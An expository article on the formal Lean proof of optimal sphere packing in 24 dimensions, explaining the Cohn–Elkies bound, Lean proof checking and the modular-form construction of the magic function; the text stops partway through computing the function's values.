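# The Lean formalization of the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof by Math, Inc.'s Gauss

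## Sphere packing, a bound on density, and proofs checked in Lean

The sphere packing problem asks how to arrange equal, non-overlapping balls in n-dimensional space to fill as much of it as possible. In 24 dimensions, the best arrangement has a ball centred on every point of the Leech lattice, an exceptionally symmetric set of points that Leech discovered in 1967. Cohn, Kumar and colleagues proved this in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2017). They had found the proof in March 2016, within a week after Maryna Viazovska, one of the five authors, released her solution of the 8-dimensional problem.

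In early 2026 Gauss, an AI agent that the company Math, Inc. developed, translated the 24-dimensional proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments against the rules of logic. The work took about two weeks and came shortly after Gauss had finished the 8-dimensional case. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), no other Fields Medal-winning result of this century had a formal proof. (Viazovska received the medal in 2022.)

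The paper and the Lean code both depend on a theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which uses a suitable function to give an upper bound on packing density. Its proof requires little beyond Fourier series.

### Packings and their densities

Packing equal coins on a table is the two-dimensional case of sphere packing. In straight rows and columns, each coin of diameter 1 sits in its own unit square and covers π/4 of it, or 78.5 per cent. If every second row shifts sideways by half a coin, the rows fit closer together, each coin touches six others, and the coverage rises to 90.7 per cent, the highest possible.

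In general, a sphere packing is a collection of balls of one size whose interiors do not meet. Its density is the fraction of space that the balls cover. Since space is infinite, the definition needs a limit: take a large ball $B_R$ of radius R about the origin, measure the share of it that the packing P covers, and let R grow. For some irregular packings this share never settles down, and so Cohn (2016), in *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, uses the upper density,

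$$\limsup_{R\to\infty}\frac{\operatorname{vol}(B_R\cap P)}{\operatorname{vol}(B_R)},$$

which always exists. The optimal density in n dimensions is the supremum of this number over all packings. A theorem of Groemer guarantees that some packing attains it, and attains it as an honest limit. The densest packing is never strictly unique, however. Remove one ball, or a million, and the density stays the same.

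Most packings that mathematicians can write down come from lattices. To make a lattice in n dimensions, choose n linearly independent vectors and take every combination of them with whole-number coefficients. The chosen vectors are the edges of a slanted box, the fundamental cell, and copies of this box tile space with one lattice point for each copy. The volume of the cell is the absolute value of a determinant; the usual notation for it is $\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$, where Λ is the lattice. If the shortest nonzero vector in Λ has length r, then balls of radius r/2 centred on the lattice points just touch, and the density is

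$$\frac{\operatorname{vol}(B_{r/2})}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \operatorname{vol}(B_{\rho})=\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{(n/2)!}\,\rho^n .$$

(For odd n, (n/2)! means Γ(n/2+1).) The centres of the nestled coins form a lattice with r = 1 and a cell of area √3/2. Each coin has area π/4, so the formula gives a density of π/√12 = 0.9069.

A periodic packing is slightly more general. Its centres are finitely many shifted copies of one lattice, and with N copies the density is N times what the formula above gives. In every dimension, periodic packings can come arbitrarily close to the optimal density. One can take a very good packing, keep only the balls that lie inside a huge box, and repeat the box through all of space; the loss near the walls becomes negligible as the box grows. An upper limit on the density of periodic packings is therefore an upper limit for all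 packings. Nothing similar seems to hold for lattices. In 10 dimensions, as Cohn points out, the best known periodic packing is more than 8 per cent denser than the best known lattice packing, so it is somewhat surprising that lattice packings are optimal in 8 and 24 dimensions.

### Dimensions with a known optimum

In one dimension the problem is trivial, since intervals laid end to end fill the line. Thue solved it in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the usual way of stacking oranges has density π/√18, about 0.7405. Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing is denser, and Thomas Hales announced a long computer-assisted proof in 1998. Dimensions 8 and 24 were solved in 2016, and the problem remains open in every other dimension between 3 and 24.

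A preprint of September 2026 would add a sixth case. Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*, argue that the optimal density in four dimensions is π²/16, about 0.617, which the lattice $D_4$ attains. They set out to show that each ball of radius 1 has a Voronoi cell, the region of points nearer to its centre than to any other ball's centre, of volume at least 8. Since the ball has volume π²/2, the density bound follows. The argument divides into cases by the number of neighbours that touch the ball, and the case of 23 is the hardest. Lean has checked several parts of the argument, including a certificate for an inequality in the 23-neighbour case, but not the whole, so dimension 4 does not yet have the standing of the other five.

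Another 2026 advance concerns very high dimensions, where nobody can predict what the densest packings look like. The best general upper bound had been Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein's from 1978, which showed that density in dimension $n$ falls at least about as fast as $2^{-0.599n}$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes better upper bounds that an internal version of the company's Astra model found, together with a Lean certificate. Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish* describes this as breaking a 48-year-old barrier. The new bounds do not determine the exact maximum density in any new dimension.

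### The Cohn–Elkies bound

To prove a packing optimal, one has to rule out every competitor, including irregular ones that nobody can describe. Cohn and Elkies found a way to do this with a single function. The Fourier transform of a function f on n-dimensional space is

$$\widehat f(y)=\int_{\mathbb{R}^n} e^{-2\pi i\langle x,y\rangle}\,f(x)\,dx ,$$

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the ordinary inner product. A Schwartz function is one that is infinitely differentiable and that, together with all its derivatives, shrinks faster than any power of 1/|x|. Cohn and colleagues state the bound in this form:

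Take a real-valued Schwartz function f on $\mathbb{R}^n$ and a number r > 0, and suppose that

- $f(0)=\widehat f(0)=1$,
- $f(x)\le 0$ whenever $|x|\ge r$,
- $\widehat f(y)\ge 0$ for every y.

Then no sphere packing in $\mathbb{R}^n$ has a density above $\dfrac{\pi^{n/2}}{(n/2)!}\left(\dfrac r2\right)^{n}$.

The upper bound on density is the volume of a ball of radius r/2, so a function f with a smaller r gives a stronger bound. Mathematicians call f the auxiliary function, and it does not itself describe a packing.

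The proof uses the Poisson summation formula, which relates a sum over a lattice Λ to a sum over its dual lattice Λ\*. The dual consists of all vectors y for which ⟨x, y⟩ is a whole number for every x in Λ. To see where the formula comes from, add up the values of f at all the points x + t, with t fixed and x running through Λ. Moving t by a lattice vector only reshuffles the terms, so the total is a periodic function of t and has a Fourier series. The waves $e^{2\pi i\langle y,t\rangle}$ with the right period are exactly those with y in Λ\*, and a short calculation gives each the coefficient $\widehat f(y)/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$. At t = 0 this becomes

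$$\sum_{x\in\Lambda} f(x)=\sum_{y\in\Lambda^*}\frac{\widehat f(y)}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)}.$$

Now let Λ be any lattice and f any function that meets the conditions. The proof for lattice packings runs as follows.

1. Enlarging or shrinking a whole packing does not alter its density, so assume that the shortest nonzero vector of Λ has length exactly r. The balls then have radius r/2, and the density is $\operatorname{vol}(B_{r/2})/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$. It is enough to show that the cell has volume at least 1.
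2. On the left of Poisson's formula, every x other than 0 has length at least r, so f(x) ≤ 0. Dropping those terms can only raise the sum, which is therefore at most f(0) = 1.
3. On the right, every term is at least 0. Dropping all of them except y = 0 can only lower the sum, so the right-hand side is at least $\widehat f(0)/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)=1/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$.
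4. The two sides are equal. Hence $1\ge 1/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$, and the cell has volume at least 1.

Periodic packings need only a little more bookkeeping. If the centres are the copies of Λ shifted by $t_1,\dots,t_N$, sum f over all differences between centres, that is, over all vectors $t_j-t_k+x$. Poisson summation gives

$$\sum_{x\in\Lambda}\,\sum_{j,k=1}^{N} f(x+t_j-t_k)=\sum_{y\in\Lambda^*}\frac{\widehat f(y)}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)}\,|S(y)|^2 ,$$

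where $S(y)=e^{2\pi i\langle y,t_1\rangle}+\dots+e^{2\pi i\langle y,t_N\rangle}$.

The zero difference occurs N times on the left and every other difference has length at least r, so the left side is at most N. The squared factor on the right is never negative and equals N² at y = 0, so the right side is at least $N^2/\operatorname{vol}(\mathbb{R}^n/\Lambda)$. The cell therefore has volume at least N, as the density bound requires. Because periodic packings approximate all others, the theorem holds for every packing.

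### When the bound is exact

Cohn remarks that this argument may look absurdly inefficient, since it starts from a deep identity and then throws away nearly every term. The bound can match the density of an actual lattice only if all the discarded terms are zero.

Suppose that Λ attains the bound, so that its cell has volume 1. Then, by the inequalities in the proof, both sums in Poisson's formula equal 1. The terms f(x) with x ≠ 0 add up to zero, and none of them is positive, so each is zero. Similarly, $\widehat f(y)=0$ for every nonzero y in the dual lattice. We can also replace f by its average over all rotations about the origin, because averaging preserves every condition in the theorem. The averaged function depends only on |x|, so it must vanish at the length of every nonzero vector of Λ.

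This determines much of the shape of a perfect auxiliary function, often called a magic function. At distances beyond r, f may touch zero but not cross it, so its roots there should be double. At r itself a single root is enough, since f can change from positive to negative there. The transform $\widehat f$ may never be negative, so all its roots should be double. Placing the roots of either f or $\widehat f$ alone is easy, but placing both at once is difficult because any change to a function also changes its transform. Cohn traces this obstacle to the same source as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

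In one dimension a magic function is easy to write down. Let f(x) = 1 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere, so that its graph is a triangle. Its transform is

$$\widehat f(y)=\left(\frac{\sin \pi y}{\pi y}\right)^{2},$$

with the value 1 at y = 0. As a square it is never negative. Also f(0) = 1, and f(x) ≤ 0 as soon as |x| ≥ 1, so r = 1. The bound is the length of an interval of radius 1/2, which is 1, and the intervals of length 1 centred on the whole numbers do fill the line. The roots are where they should be, too. The lattice here is the set of whole numbers, which is its own dual, and both f and $\widehat f$ vanish at every whole number except 0.

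Strictly, the theorem above does not cover this example, because the triangle function f has corners and so is not a Schwartz function. Its transform decays only like 1/y². The version that Cohn and Elkies published in 2003 requires only that, for some δ > 0, $|f(x)|$ and $|\widehat f(x)|$ are bounded by a constant multiple of $(1+|x|)^{-n-\delta}$. The triangle function meets this condition with n = 1 and δ = 1.

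### The bound in 24 and 8 dimensions

The Leech lattice is an even unimodular lattice, which means that the inner product of any two of its vectors is a whole number, there is one lattice point per unit of volume, and every squared length is even. Every nonzero vector in such a lattice therefore has length √2, √4, √6 or the square root of a larger even number. Even unimodular lattices exist only in dimensions that are multiples of 8. In 24 dimensions, the Leech lattice is the only one, up to rotation and reflection, with no vectors of length √2. Its shortest nonzero vectors have length 2, so the balls in its packing have radius 1. Since there is one ball per unit of volume, the packing's density equals the volume of a 24-dimensional ball of radius 1.

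Put n = 24 and r = 2 into the Cohn–Elkies bound and the same number comes out:

$$\frac{\pi^{12}}{12!}\left(\frac 22\right)^{24}=\frac{\pi^{12}}{12!}=0.0019295743\ldots$$

An auxiliary function with r = 2 proves that no packing in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech lattice. The Leech lattice is even and unimodular, and therefore its own dual, so equality in the bound requires both f and $\widehat f$ to vanish at √4, √6, √8 and so on.

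The Leech lattice's density of 0.19 per cent is more than 30,000 times the minimum that a simple argument guarantees for any 24-dimensional packing with no room for another ball. If all the radii in such a packing are doubled, the enlarged balls cover the whole of space, because an uncovered point could have been the centre of another ball. In n dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by $2^n$, so the original balls fill at least a fraction $2^{-n}$ of space. For n = 24, this is about 0.000006 per cent.

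The E8 lattice, the only even unimodular lattice in 8 dimensions, has shortest nonzero vectors of length √2. With n = 8 and r = √2 the bound is

$$\frac{\pi^4}{4!}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^{8}=\frac{\pi^4}{24\cdot 16}=\frac{\pi^4}{384}=0.2536\ldots,$$

which is again the density of the lattice itself.

Numerical searches had shown that these dimensions are exceptional long before anyone had a formula for either function. The table compares the density of the best known packing with the smallest Cohn–Elkies bound that such searches give. The figures are from Cohn, with densities rounded down and bounds rounded up.

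| Dimension | Best known density | Cohn–Elkies bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000000000 | 1.000000000 |
| 2 | 0.906899682 | 0.906899683 |
| 3 | 0.740480489 | 0.779746762 |
| 4 | 0.616850275 | 0.647704966 |
| 8 | 0.253669507 | 0.253669508 |
| 16 | 0.0147081643 | 0.0251941308 |
| 24 | 0.0019295743 | 0.0019295744 |

In dimensions 3, 4 and 16, no choice of f can close the gap, so work on dimension 4 has to use other methods. In 2 dimensions the numbers appear to agree, but nobody had found the magic function by 2016. Thue's theorem does not depend on it. Cohn and Elkies conjectured in 2003 that magic functions exist in 8 and 24 dimensions. Agreement to many decimal places was strong evidence but did not rule out a tiny discrepancy further along, so the optimality of both lattices remained unproved for another thirteen years.

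### Statements and proofs in Lean

A patient reader can check the proof of the Cohn–Elkies bound, but the construction of the 24-dimensional magic function is much longer, and an error in it would be easier to miss. A formal proof does not depend on a reader's patience to catch such errors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking.

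Lean is a proof assistant, a language for definitions and proofs together with the software that checks them. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like the data types in programming, and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, traces the use of this idea in software to de Bruijn's Automath of 1967.

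Here is a complete Lean theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that if two natural numbers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The proof comes after `:=`. Its first two lines use the assumptions to write a = m + m and b = n + n. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations and inequalities of this kind, to do the arithmetic.

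Lean uses these instructions to build a proof with every logical step spelled out, then passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. Procedures like `omega` can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. For the same reason, the check does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions. If the kernel is sound, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the definitions.

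The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are the right ones. Suppose that `Even` had been defined so that every number counts as even. The theorem above would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would show nothing about even numbers as we normally understand them. The sphere-packing theorem carries the same kind of risk because its statement depends on definitions of density, packings and the Leech lattice. People therefore have to read those definitions, though they don't need to read the proof.

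Few projects define everything from scratch. The definition of `Even` comes from mathlib, Lean's shared library, which any project can cite. By Hales's account in October 2026, mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. It already contains this theorem about even numbers, so `exact ha.add hb` could replace the three lines of proof above.

An author who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, and other proofs can use it. This lets a team state a hundred lemmas first and then prove them in any order. A theorem that depends on even one `sorry` remains unproved, so the usual test of a finished project is that its code is sorry-free.

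Large projects also work from a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that splits the proof into small statements and links each one to its counterpart in Lean. Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues publish the blueprint for their formalization of the 8-dimensional theorem on their website, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*, with a graph showing which statements depend on which. A contributor can pick one statement and work on it without mastering the rest of the proof.

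Until recently, people wrote almost all formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of Hales's theorem in three dimensions took about 20 person-years of work and runs to about 500,000 lines. In autoformalization, an AI system reads an ordinary mathematical text, such as the PDF of a paper, and writes the formal proof. Hales says this became practical in 2026 and cites Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. He calls Math, Inc.'s work on the prime number theorem in September 2025 a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck.

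## March 2016: the auxiliary function for 24 dimensions

Before March 2016, mathematicians knew the 24-dimensional magic function only through numerical approximations. Cohn and Kumar had looked for it among products of a polynomial in |x|² and the bell curve $e^{-\pi|x|^2}$. De Laat and Vallentin (2016) recount in *A breakthrough in sphere packing* that a polynomial of degree 803 with 3,000-digit coefficients was enough to show that no packing in 24 dimensions is more than $1+1.65\times10^{-30}$ times as dense as the Leech lattice. But a product of this kind has only finitely many roots, and the magic function needs infinitely many. Cohn (2022) recalls in *The work of Maryna Viazovska* that he worried at first that somebody else would find an easy solution, and later that nobody would find any solution in his lifetime.

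### The week of 14 March

Viazovska, then a postdoctoral researcher in Berlin, had started working on the 8-dimensional problem about three years earlier at Andrii Bondarenko's suggestion. Danylo Radchenko worked on it with them for a time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sphere Packing Solved in Higher Dimensions* (2016), both men eventually turned to other problems and she continued alone. On Monday, 14 March 2016, Viazovska's *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016) gave an explicit formula for the magic function in 8 dimensions.

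Cohn wrote to congratulate her that night and asked whether the method might extend to the Leech lattice. She told Quanta Magazine that she felt she had earned a rest but tried to be useful. Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller and Radchenko completed the team.

Cohn and Miller had already been studying the unknown functions numerically. On 15 March they submitted a preprint reporting that, if f(0) = 1, the coefficient of |x|² in the Taylor series appeared to be a rational number, which nobody could explain. In 24 dimensions, the apparent values were −14347/5460 for f and −205/156 for its transform.

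Miller described the rest of the week in an interview with de Laat and Vallentin. The group read Viazovska's paper on Tuesday morning, and by Wednesday they knew which properties the 24-dimensional ingredients needed. On Thursday they had a finite-dimensional space of candidates and a program to search it, using the conjectured rational numbers to test candidates. The search produced one half of the function on Thursday night and the other half on Friday morning. Graphs indicated that the necessary inequalities held, but the group had not yet proved them rigorously. The five posted their 12-page paper on 21 March.

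The method was Viazovska's, but the 24-dimensional theorem is joint work, and the Fields Medal citations reflect this distinction. The short citation in the International Mathematical Union's *The Fields Medal 2022* (2022) names the E8 proof and refers more generally to further contributions to related extremal and interpolation problems. The Leech lattice appears only in the long citation, which credits all five authors. That citation also covers Viazovska's work with Radchenko on recovering a function from its values and those of its Fourier transform at the square roots of whole numbers, and a later theorem by the same five authors that the E8 and Leech lattices minimise energy for a wide class of repulsive forces.

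### Modular and quasimodular forms

Viazovska built her function from modular forms. A modular form of weight k is a holomorphic function g on the upper half-plane, the set of complex numbers z with positive imaginary part, that satisfies

$$g(z+1)=g(z),\qquad g(-1/z)=z^k g(z)$$

and stays bounded as the imaginary part of z grows. Because of the first equation, g has a series in powers of $q=e^{2\pi i z}$, its q-series. High in the half-plane q is tiny, so the first few terms determine how g behaves there.

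The Leech lattice has a modular form of its own, of weight 12:

$$1+196560\,q^2+16773120\,q^3+\cdots$$

The coefficient of $q^n$ is the number of lattice vectors of squared length 2n. There is no q term because the lattice has no vectors of length √2, and the coefficient 196,560 is the number of shortest vectors. The equation for −1/z comes from Poisson summation, since the lattice is its own dual. Modular forms were an obvious place to look for the magic functions because they are so closely linked to lattices, and Cohn reports that number theorists had hoped to use them since 2003. The difficulty was that a modular form does not resemble a function on 24-dimensional space that decays in every direction.

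The ingredients are four standard series:

$$\begin{aligned}E_2&=1-24q-72q^2-\cdots, & E_4&=1+240q+2160q^2+\cdots,\\ E_6&=1-504q-16632q^2-\cdots, & \Delta&=\frac{E_4^3-E_6^2}{1728}=q-24q^2+252q^3-\cdots\end{aligned}$$

$E_4$, $E_6$ and Δ are modular forms of weights 4, 6 and 12, and multiplying forms adds their weights. Δ has no zeros in the upper half-plane, so dividing a modular form by it introduces no poles there. The quotient still satisfies both equations, but it may grow like $q^{-1}$ high in the half-plane. Number theorists call such a function weakly holomorphic. Its weight can be negative, which is impossible for a nonzero modular form in the strict sense.

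$E_2$ narrowly fails to be a modular form of weight 2. It satisfies

$$E_2(-1/z)=z^2E_2(z)-\frac{6iz}{\pi},$$

with an extra term at the end. A quasimodular form is a polynomial in $E_2$ whose coefficients are modular forms, and its depth is the highest power of $E_2$ that occurs. The extra term looks like a defect, but the 24-dimensional function could not do without it.

### Gaussians and the factor sin²(πr²/2)

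Below, r is |x|, and f(r) is the value of a radial function f at distance r from the origin. Applying the Fourier transform twice to a radial function gives back the same function. Therefore f is the sum of two eigenfunctions of the transform, $(f+\widehat f)/2$, which the transform leaves unchanged (eigenvalue +1), and $(f-\widehat f)/2$, whose sign it reverses (eigenvalue −1). Since f and $\widehat f$ both vanish at all the nonzero vector lengths of the Leech lattice, so do the two eigenfunctions. The problem is then to find functions a and b that vanish at those lengths, with $\widehat a=a$ and $\widehat b=-b$, and combine them.

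Gaussians are convenient for this because the transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian. In 24 dimensions, for any z in the upper half-plane,

$$e^{\pi i r^2 z}\quad\text{has the transform}\quad z^{-12}\,e^{\pi i r^2(-1/z)} .$$

For z = it this is the familiar fact that a wide bell curve has a narrow one as its transform. Taking the Fourier transform thus replaces z by −1/z, one of the two substitutions that modular forms respect. It is natural to add up Gaussians in an integral, with a modular form g as the weighting:

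$$\int_0^{i\infty} g(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2 z}\,dz .$$

If g has weight −10 and the integral converges, the result is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1. The construction uses only the equation for −1/z, not the one for z + 1. Cohn told de Laat and Vallentin that he had tried this many years earlier but failed because he had no way to put the roots where he wanted them.

Viazovska put the roots in by hand. She multiplied the integral by

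$$-4\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)=e^{\pi i r^2}-2+e^{-\pi i r^2},$$

which has a double root wherever r² is a positive even number. Multiplying $e^{\pi i r^2 z}$ by $e^{\pm\pi i r^2}$ replaces z by z ± 1, so the factor brings the neglected equation into play.

It also puts in roots that nobody wants. The sine factor vanishes at r = 0, where f should be 1, and at √2, which is not a vector length of the Leech lattice. At r = 2 it has a double root where f needs a single one. The integral has to cancel these roots by becoming infinite at the same points. Along the imaginary axis, where z = it, a growing term in the weighting function does exactly that:

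$$\int_0^\infty e^{2\pi m t}e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\pi(r^2-2m)},\qquad \int_0^\infty t\,e^{2\pi m t}e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\pi^2(r^2-2m)^2}.$$

Both formulas hold for r² > 2m. A term $e^{2\pi mt}$ gives a simple pole at r² = 2m, which turns the double root there into a single one. A term $t\,e^{2\pi mt}$ gives a double pole and removes the root. The 24-dimensional function needs double poles at r² = 0 and r² = 2, and at most a simple pole at r² = 4.

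### The eigenfunction with eigenvalue +1

For the function a, Cohn and colleagues use the quasimodular form

$$\varphi=\frac{25E_4^4-49E_6^2E_4+48E_6E_4^2E_2+(25E_6^2-49E_4^3)E_2^2}{\Delta^2}=-3657830400\,q-\cdots$$

Each term of the numerator has weight 16 and Δ² has weight 24, so φ has weight −8. Its depth is 2. For r > 2 they define

$$a(r)=-4\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)\int_0^{i\infty}\Phi(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}\,dz,\qquad \Phi(z)=z^{10}\varphi(-1/z),$$

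where Φ is just an abbreviation. Substituting the formula for $E_2(-1/z)$ into φ gives

$$\Phi(z)=z^2\varphi(z)+z\,\varphi_1(z)+\varphi_2(z).$$

The functions φ₁ and φ₂ come from the extra term in the formula for $E_2$, and neither changes when z becomes z + 1. In other words, Φ is a quadratic polynomial in z with periodic coefficients. Just as (z+1)² − 2z² + (z−1)² = 2, while the same combination of z or of a constant is zero,

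$$\Phi(z+1)-2\Phi(z)+\Phi(z-1)=2\varphi(z).$$

With this identity one can rewrite a(r) in a form that is valid for every r.

1. Replace the sine factor by its three exponentials. The term with $e^{-\pi i r^2}$ becomes an integral of Φ(z+1) up the vertical line that starts at −1, and the term with $e^{\pi i r^2}$ an integral of Φ(z−1) up the line that starts at 1. The term with −2 stays on the line from 0.
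2. Bend the outer paths inwards, so that each runs from −1 or 1 to the point i and then straight up. By Cauchy's theorem the integral of a holomorphic function does not change when its path moves within the half-plane. The condition r > 2 ensures that the integrands die away at great height, so moving the far ends makes no difference.
3. All three paths now share the stretch from i to i∞. Add the integrands there, with their coefficients, and the identity above turns the sum into 2φ(z).

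The outcome is

$$\begin{aligned}a(r)={}&\int_{-1}^{i}\Phi(z+1)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz+\int_{1}^{i}\Phi(z-1)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz\\&-2\int_0^i\Phi(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz+2\int_i^{i\infty}\varphi(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz .\end{aligned}$$

The original integral diverges for r ≤ 2, but these four converge for every real r because φ(z) decays like q as the imaginary part of z grows. Together they define the function a everywhere, and the same decay implies that a is a Schwartz function.

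Now take the Fourier transform. Each $e^{\pi i r^2z}$ turns into $z^{-12}e^{\pi i r^2(-1/z)}$. Put w = −1/z, so that $z^{-12}dz=w^{10}dw$. The substitution exchanges −1 with 1 and 0 with i∞, and leaves i where it is. In the integral that starts at −1,

$$w^{10}(z+1)^{10}=(w-1)^{10},\qquad -\frac{1}{z+1}=-1-\frac{1}{w-1},$$

and φ ignores the −1 because it is periodic. The integrand becomes Φ(w−1) and the path runs from 1 to i, so this integral has turned into the one that starts at 1. In the same way, the integral that starts at 1 turns into the one that starts at −1. The integral of −2Φ from 0 to i becomes −2φ(w) on a path down from i∞ to i; reversing the direction makes it 2φ(w) from i upwards, which is the last integral in the formula. That last integral, by the same reasoning, becomes the integral of −2Φ from 0 to i. The four integrals have changed places in pairs and their sum is the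 same as before, so $\widehat a=a$.

φ could not be an ordinary modular form. For the function $a$ to have no poles, φ(z) must tend to zero as the imaginary part of z grows, and no nonzero modular form of negative weight stays bounded in that limit. Without $E_2$ there would also be no φ₁ or φ₂, which supply all the growing terms that cancel the unwanted roots. Cohn notes the same obstacle in 8 dimensions, where a search restricted to ordinary modular forms finds no solution.

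The roots determine the coefficients 25, −49 and 48. Cohn and colleagues assumed that Δ²φ was a quasimodular form of weight 16 and depth 2 without poles. Such forms make up a five-dimensional space, spanned by the five products of $E_2$, $E_4$ and $E_6$ in the numerator. They first found φ by matching the numerical conjectures, and saw afterwards that its growth is enough to identify it. Since φ must begin with a multiple of q and 1/Δ² begins with $q^{-2}$, the numerator must have no constant term, no q term and no q² term. The constant term vanishes because every series $E_k$ begins with 1 and 25 − 49 + 48 + 25 − 49 = 0. A fourth condition excludes a term $t\,e^{4\pi t}$, because that term would remove the root at r = 2. These four linear conditions on five coefficients determine φ up to a constant factor.

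### The eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1

Constructing the function b requires a modular form that obeys slightly weaker rules. The substitutions z → z + 1 and z → −1/z generate all maps z → (az+b)/(cz+d) with whole-number coefficients and ad − bc = 1. A form for the group Γ(2) has to transform correctly only under the maps where a and d are odd and b and c are even. It is unchanged when z becomes z + 2 but may change when z becomes z + 1, so its series may contain powers of $q^{1/2}$.

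The building blocks are the theta functions

$$\Theta_{01}(z)=\sum_{n\in\mathbb Z}(-1)^ne^{\pi i n^2z},\qquad \Theta_{10}(z)=\sum_{n\in\mathbb Z}e^{\pi i(n+1/2)^2z},$$

whose fourth powers have weight 2. From them Cohn and colleagues form

$$\psi_I=\frac{\Theta_{01}^{20}\,\bigl(7\Theta_{10}^{8}+7\Theta_{01}^{4}\Theta_{10}^{4}+2\Theta_{01}^{8}\bigr)}{\Delta^2}=2q^{-2}-464q^{-1}+172128-\cdots$$

The numerator has weight 14, so ψ_I has weight 14 − 24 = −10. For r > 2,

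$$b(r)=-4\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)\int_0^{i\infty}\psi_I(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}\,dz .$$

Two companions describe how ψ_I changes under the basic substitutions: $\psi_T(z)=\psi_I(z+1)$ and $\psi_S(z)=z^{10}\psi_I(-1/z)$. The construction depends on the relation

$$\psi_S+\psi_T=\psi_I ,$$

which follows from Jacobi's identity $\Theta_{01}^4+\Theta_{10}^4=\Theta_{00}^4$, where $\Theta_{00}$ is the series for $\Theta_{01}$ without the alternating signs.

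Splitting the sine factor and bending the paths works as it did for a. Both ψ_I(z+1) and ψ_I(z−1) equal ψ_T(z), so on the shared stretch above i the integrands add up to 2ψ_T − 2ψ_I = −2ψ_S, and

$$\begin{aligned}b(r)={}&\int_{-1}^{i}\psi_T(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz+\int_{1}^{i}\psi_T(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz\\&-2\int_0^i\psi_I(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz-2\int_i^{i\infty}\psi_S(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz .\end{aligned}$$

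ψ_S shrinks like $q^{1/2}$, and again every integral converges for all r.

Under the Fourier transform and w = −1/z, each form ψ(z) turns into $w^{10}\psi(-1/w)$. This exchanges ψ_I and ψ_S. It therefore sends ψ_T = ψ_I − ψ_S to ψ_S − ψ_I = −ψ_T. The integrals from −1 and from 1 trade places and acquire a minus sign. The integral of −2ψ_I from 0 to i becomes −2ψ_S on the path from i∞ down to i, or +2ψ_S from i upwards, the negative of the last integral in the formula. The last integral likewise becomes the negative of the one from 0 to i. Hence $\widehat b=-b$. (In 8 dimensions the corresponding argument for both eigenfunctions still lacked a Lean proof when Gauss joined the project, according to Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*.)

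The ratio 7 : 7 : 2 follows from the decay of ψ_S and the relation ψ_S + ψ_T = ψ_I. Forms of weight 14 for Γ(2) are combinations of the eight products $\Theta_{01}^{4j}\Theta_{10}^{28-4j}$, with j from 0 to 7. The decay of ψ_S rules out every product with j below 5. Writing the relation in terms of the remaining three products and comparing coefficients gives the ratio.

### The magic function and two of its values

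Cohn and colleagues combine the two eigenfunctions into

$$f(r)=-\frac{\pi i}{113218560}\,a(r)-\frac{i}{262080\,\pi}\,b(r).$$

The formula for $f$ includes factors of $i$ because $a$ and $b$ take purely imaginary values. Since $\widehat a=a$ and $\widehat b=-b$, the transform $\widehat f$ has the same formula with a plus sign in front of the $b$ term.

To find a(0), put z = it in the definition of a. The integral becomes

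$$a(r)=4i\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)\int_0^\infty t^{10}\varphi(i/t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt ,$$

and the q-series of φ₁ and φ₂ show how the weighting function grows:

$$\pi^2\,t^{10}\varphi(i/t)=-864\,e^{4\pi t}+(725760\,\pi t-2218752)\,e^{2\pi t}+113218560\,\pi t-223140096+\cdots$$

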